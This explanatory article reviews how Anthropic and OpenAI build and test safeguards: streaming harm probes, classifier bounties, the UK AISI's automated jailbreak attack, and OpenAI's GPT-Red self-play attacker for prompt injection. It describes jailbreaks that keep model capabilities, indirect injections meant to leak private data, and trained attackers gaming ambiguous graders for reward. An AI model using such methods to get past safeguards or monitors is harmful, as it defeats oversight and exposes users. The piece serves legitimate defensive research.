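The probe has to judge an answer while Claude is still writing it, but each training label covers a whole conversation. If a conversation starts innocently and ends with a dangerous recipe, simple training would teach the probe that the innocent opening is harmful too. Cunningham and colleagues reduce this problem by giving each token its own weight in the training loss:

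w_t = exp(z_t / τ) / Σ exp(z_k / τ)

Here z_t is the probe's harm score at token t, averaged over the last 16 tokens. The sum runs over all tokens k in the conversation, and τ controls how strongly the highest scores dominate. With τ at 1 and scores of −3, −3 and 2, the third token gets about 99% of the weight, so the label hardly affects the two harmless ones. In a harmless conversation, the same formula puts most of the weight on the highest score. Training therefore penalizes one confident false alarm heavily, which is appropriate because a single flag can interrupt the answer.

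The probe was trained on generated conversations labeled by another Constitutional Classifier, so it could have inherited that classifier's mistakes. But its scores correlated less with a separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores did with each other. On about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers whose work was not used in the training data, the probe and a classifier together stopped more attacks than either did alone. Components that share training data can evidently still make different errors if they use different signals. However, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests.

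Throughout December 2025, Anthropic ran the final system in shadow mode, alongside the live safeguards, on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe passed about 5.5% of the traffic to the second stage, and the complete system flagged 0.05% of queries. Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on this system without finding a universal jailbreak.

They had not found a universal jailbreak for the third system either, if a jailbreak only counts when it gets answers as detailed as an unguarded model's. According to a footnote in the paper, experts outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for that system, using automated tools and substantial effort. A bounty can therefore go unwon because it didn't involve the right people or tools.

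### Outside tests of the classifiers

In February 2026, researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute reported in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* that a fully automated attack defeated both Anthropic's classifiers and the input classifier of OpenAI's GPT-5. The attack needed hundreds of thousands of queries and triggered many flags, so a company that monitors accounts for suspicious activity might catch it even though the classifiers eventually fail.

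Anthropic had been somewhat reassured by the damage that jailbreaks do to a model's abilities. Cunningham and colleagues found that two attacks lowered Claude Opus 4's score on a hard science exam from 74.2% to 32.3% and 49%, but warned that attackers could probably do better. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) reports that the AISI attack got at least 92% of 25 harmful biology requests past the deployed classifier on each of three Claude models, while reducing the models' abilities by less than 5%.

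The bounty measured what paid volunteers found in a limited time, while the institute's researchers built a specialised tool, so the two results don't directly contradict each other. But the institute's results are the better guide to what the classifier can stop by itself when the attacker is well equipped.

### How GPT-Red learns to attack

OpenAI's programme concerns prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions that a model ought to ignore. In a direct injection, the user tries to override the developer's rules. In an indirect injection, the instructions are in something the model reads while working, such as an email or a web page, and may tell it to send private data to a stranger. OpenAI had already used reinforcement learning to train an attacker against its web browser's agent (OpenAI, *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks*, 2025).

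Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, started the new attacker from GPT-5.5, then the company's best model. They trained it with about as much computing power as OpenAI uses for the reinforcement learning of a recent GPT-5 model. Several defenders learned at the same time. Each round of self-play goes like this:

1. The system picks a task, a defender, a place where an outsider could plausibly insert text, and a goal for the attacker, such as leaking simulated private data.
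2. The attacker writes a draft and tries it on the defender. It usually sees what the defender did, revises the draft and tries again.
3. The attacker submits a final version, and the system discards the practice attempts.
4. Automatic checks decide whether the attack is valid. An invalid attack earns nothing.
5. The system inserts the attack into the defender's task, and the defender carries on from there.
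6. The attacker earns a reward if it reaches its goal. The defender earns one for resisting and completing its original task.
7. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

Step 2 differs from the self-play research of Liu and colleagues, in which the attacker rewrote each request without trying out drafts. The defender's reward for finishing its task also discourages over-refusal, because a defender that stops at the first odd sentence gets less reward.

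In a smaller experiment, Wallace and colleagues compared this loop with attackers that didn't learn, with and without the chance to test drafts. Defenders trained against the learning attacker improved fastest and ended up the most robust. This is better evidence for training against adaptive attackers than Liu and colleagues' comparison, because the other defenders here also trained on attacks, not just on plain requests.

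According to OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-Red* (2026), the finished attacker wrote injections for training GPT-5.6, which was released in July 2026. GPT-5.6 was not one of the defenders in GPT-Red's main training run. Earlier versions of the attacker had written injections for training several previous models. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red internal.

### Checks against invalid attacks

An attacker rewarded for success will cheat if it can, for example by changing parts of the task that no outsider could reach. A defender trained on such attacks would learn to resist attacks that could not happen in practice. OpenAI therefore limits the attacker to one tool result or a set of unprotected files. The system may also restrict an attack's length or require the attack to match the format of the text it replaces. Some of these checks are ordinary programs, and others are language models.

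Different tasks need different checks. If the attacker replaces an image, the new image has to keep the facts the defender needs for its original task. For jailbreaks, where the attacker tries to get forbidden information, the checks reject any attack in which the attacker already provides the information and only asks for it in another form, such as a translation. They also reject conversations that don't look like a user wrote them.

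This last check could create a blind spot, because real attackers do send strange text. If the check wrongly rejects a type of attack, the attacker gets no reward for it and stops producing it, so the defender never trains on it. Wallace and colleagues inspected the checks by hand and judged them highly effective, but report no error rates.

The programs that grade whether an attack succeeded make mistakes too. Some trained attackers found cases where the rules were ambiguous and the grading program counted a reasonable reply as a violation. The attacker then earns a reward even though the reply was harmless, and the defender learns to avoid such replies. OpenAI later revised some of its evaluations to remove these ambiguities.

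### One defender or several

In OpenAI's early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of strategies, even though the defender was also learning. Liu and colleagues saw the same collapse when their attacker trained against a defender that never changed.

Adding more defenders widened the range of attacks. When each defender resists different tricks, the attacker has to find the current one's weakness. Wallace and colleagues trained an attacker against nine fixed defenders, then tested the attacks it had found for each one on the other eight. Many failed, which suggests that the attacker had tailored them to specific defenders.

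The evidence for this is fairly informal. The paper doesn't report how many kinds of attack each method produced, and attacks can fail to carry over for reasons other than a lack of variety. As far as the paper describes them, the defenders were all OpenAI models. They probably share some weaknesses, so the attacker could still come to rely on one of those.

### Who wrote the test attacks

GPT-Red supplied most of the attacks in the tests of GPT-5.6, as well as attacks for its training. Humans supplied two of the test sets:

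| Test of GPT-5.6 | Who wrote the attacks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Strong attacks, datasets and a whole field of work (agentic coding) kept out of training | GPT-Red | Resisted 50–89%, depending on the set |
| Repeat of a 2025 red-teaming competition, with new attacks on the same scenarios | GPT-Red | Under 4% of attacks succeeded |
| Original attacks from that competition | Humans | Resisted all of them, after correction of one grading error |
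| Five sets of direct injections | GPT-Red and related attackers | Large gains over GPT-5.1; on one set, resistance rose from 5.2% to 95.9% |
| Attacks from Tensor Trust, an online game | Humans | Better than GPT-5.1 |

The scores of 50–89% are the most informative about generalisation, although they look the worst. Wallace and colleagues ranked some of GPT-Red's attacks by how often they worked on a defender, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. They also tested it on types of task it had not been trained on. Because they chose attacks that had already worked on other models, an ordinary attack would succeed less often than these scores suggest. Faulty labels also kept some scores below 100%.

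The perfect score on the human attacks is weaker evidence than it looks, because people wrote those attacks in 2025 against older models and could not adjust them after seeing how GPT-5.6 responded. The result still shows that training on a model's attacks carried over to attacks written by humans.

GPT-Red can adjust its attacks, which makes the repeated competition harder in that respect. Against GPT-5.1, it succeeded in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for the human competitors. Some of this advantage came from testing drafts. GPT-5.5 did about as well as the humans without that option and much better with it. Wallace and colleagues add that people may find scenarios or kinds of attack that GPT-Red wouldn't consider.

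OpenAI emphasises in its announcement that GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the three GPT-5.6 models, fails on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. Indirect injections succeed far more often, at rates of 3.77% for Sol, 3.32% for the mid-sized Terra and 2.94% for the small Luna, according to company figures reported in TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). If attempts succeeded independently, an attacker with 20 tries against Sol would have about a 54% chance of succeeding at least once. These tests exclude the other safeguards used in production, so the real rate should be lower.

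Results were weaker on a separate set of known injections. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the company's report on the models' risks and safeguards, Sol resisted every attack that came through connected services such as email, but only 91.0% of a stronger set that came through web search and other tools.

### Areas with less training

Wallace and colleagues report that GPT-Red had less training on tasks with images, attacks spread over several messages, and jailbreaks. In OpenAI's own tests of jailbreaks over several messages, run without the surrounding safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol did about as well as GPT-5.5. So the model improved greatly against prompt injection, where GPT-Red was strongest, and hardly at all against jailbreaks. This would be expected if the benefit depends on coverage, but GPT-5.6 differs from GPT-5.5 in many other ways and nobody ran a controlled comparison.

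OpenAI reports that it also tested general ability and over-refusal, and found that general ability had not declined. The announcement gives no figures for over-refusal, so readers can't weigh it against the gain as they can with Anthropic's classifiers.

### Outside tests of GPT-5.6

The most informative outside tests of GPT-5.6 looked for jailbreaks. AISI tested the complete set of safeguards in several rounds, and OpenAI made repairs after each one. OpenAI reports that AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round, often within hours, and that these jailbreaks appeared not to reduce the model's abilities. OpenAI worked to fix the specific jailbreaks before release, but AISI expected that further testing would reveal similar ones.

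OpenAI's own automated search used over 700,000 GPU hours to look for universal jailbreaks and tested them on CyberGym, a benchmark of cybersecurity tasks. With the best jailbreak found, the model initially solved 10.0% of the tasks despite the safeguards, and after repairs it solved none. The 0% result applies only to that jailbreak, which the repairs targeted. The institute's findings show that other attacks remained.

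The institute's testers had advantages that real attackers lack. They could read the conversation-monitoring model's reasoning and the exact wording of the policy, and they could see immediately how the classifiers had labelled each attempt. Four private firms had similar access for more than a month, and OpenAI reports that it dealt with all their findings before launch. An ordinary attacker would probably need longer than a few hours, but the system card doesn't estimate how much longer.

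An outsider's jailbreak does not directly test resistance to prompt injection, which was GPT-Red's main purpose, so it does not show that GPT-5.6 is weak in that area. However, the impressive prompt-injection figures come from OpenAI's own evaluations, and TechRepublic notes that independent testing is still needed to show how well they carry over to other applications.

Outside specialists found failures in both companies' safeguards that one would not expect from the developers' headline figures. The specialists used new methods or unusual access, while the headline figures came from attackers with limited time or from models the company had trained itself. The difference is too consistent to ignore, but it also reflects the tests' different purposes. AISI was looking for any way through, whereas a success rate averages over many attempts.

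### Failures that nobody detects

The refusal rate on live traffic is the share of conversations that a safeguard flagged. It doesn't show how many of the flags were correct or how many harmful conversations the safeguard missed. Suppose a million conversations include 100 harmful ones and a classifier flags 500. Those 500 could include 90 of the harmful ones or 20, and the refusal rate would be 0.05% in both cases.

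Having people read a sample of the conversations that passed the safeguard is an inefficient way to find rare failures. If one in 100,000 of those conversations is harmful, a team that reads 10,000 has about a 90% chance of finding none. A developer can instead test the safeguard on cases known to be harmful. OpenAI built a set of such cases from difficult real conversations, cases from its investigators and generated examples. Its monitoring system caught 94.8% of the biology cases and 80.6% of the cybersecurity cases. OpenAI used the generated examples for behaviour it had not seen in production, so the test for that behaviour depends on a model's prediction of what an attack would look like.

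Results from tests and production can also differ without either being clearly wrong. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a system card for the August versions of the models, reports that 90.1% of the new Sol model's replies in simulated conversations about self-harm were acceptable, down from 96.7% for the model it replaced. In trials with real users, OpenAI saw no increase in bad replies. The simulated users may have been unrealistically difficult, or the trials may have missed rare failures. OpenAI said it would investigate the difference.

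### Attackers who change

Before releasing GPT-5.6, OpenAI took past conversations with GPT-5.5 and had the new model write the final reply, to forecast how often ordinary use would produce forbidden content. For GPT-5.5, the typical forecast was within a factor of about 1.2 of the real rate. But the users in those conversations were responding to GPT-5.5 and its safeguards, so the replays can't show what else attackers will try when they meet a new defence.

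The public challenge shows the problem on a small scale. After five days nobody had got through, but within two more days four people had. In a live system, the developer can respond during those two days, so the speed of repair matters as well as the safeguard's initial strength. Anthropic and OpenAI both describe rapid-response work, but neither reports how long a typical repair takes or how often a slightly altered attack gets past it.

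### Several safeguards acting at once

GPT-5.6 Sol has four safeguards against harmful use: the model's own refusals, classifiers on its activations, a monitoring model, and rules for suspending accounts. If harmful use stays low, any of these could be responsible. GPT-5.6 Sol refused severe biology requests slightly less reliably than GPT-5.5 (94.3% safe replies, compared with 95.8%), but OpenAI also added new classifiers. A count of incidents in production would reflect the combined effect of both changes and whatever GPT-Red contributed.

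Sharma and colleagues separated the effects of some of the layers by replaying a sample of queries from their bounty. About 16% succeeded against a model with no safety training and 14% against one with it. An input classifier lowered this to 2%, and an output classifier to 0.5%, so the classifiers accounted for nearly all of the reduction. However, the red-teamers had written these queries to get past the classifiers, often by making the questions milder, which probably explains why so few succeeded even against the unprotected model. People attacking a model with no classifiers would have written different queries, so the 14% doesn't measure how well the safety-trained model's refusals would have worked alone.
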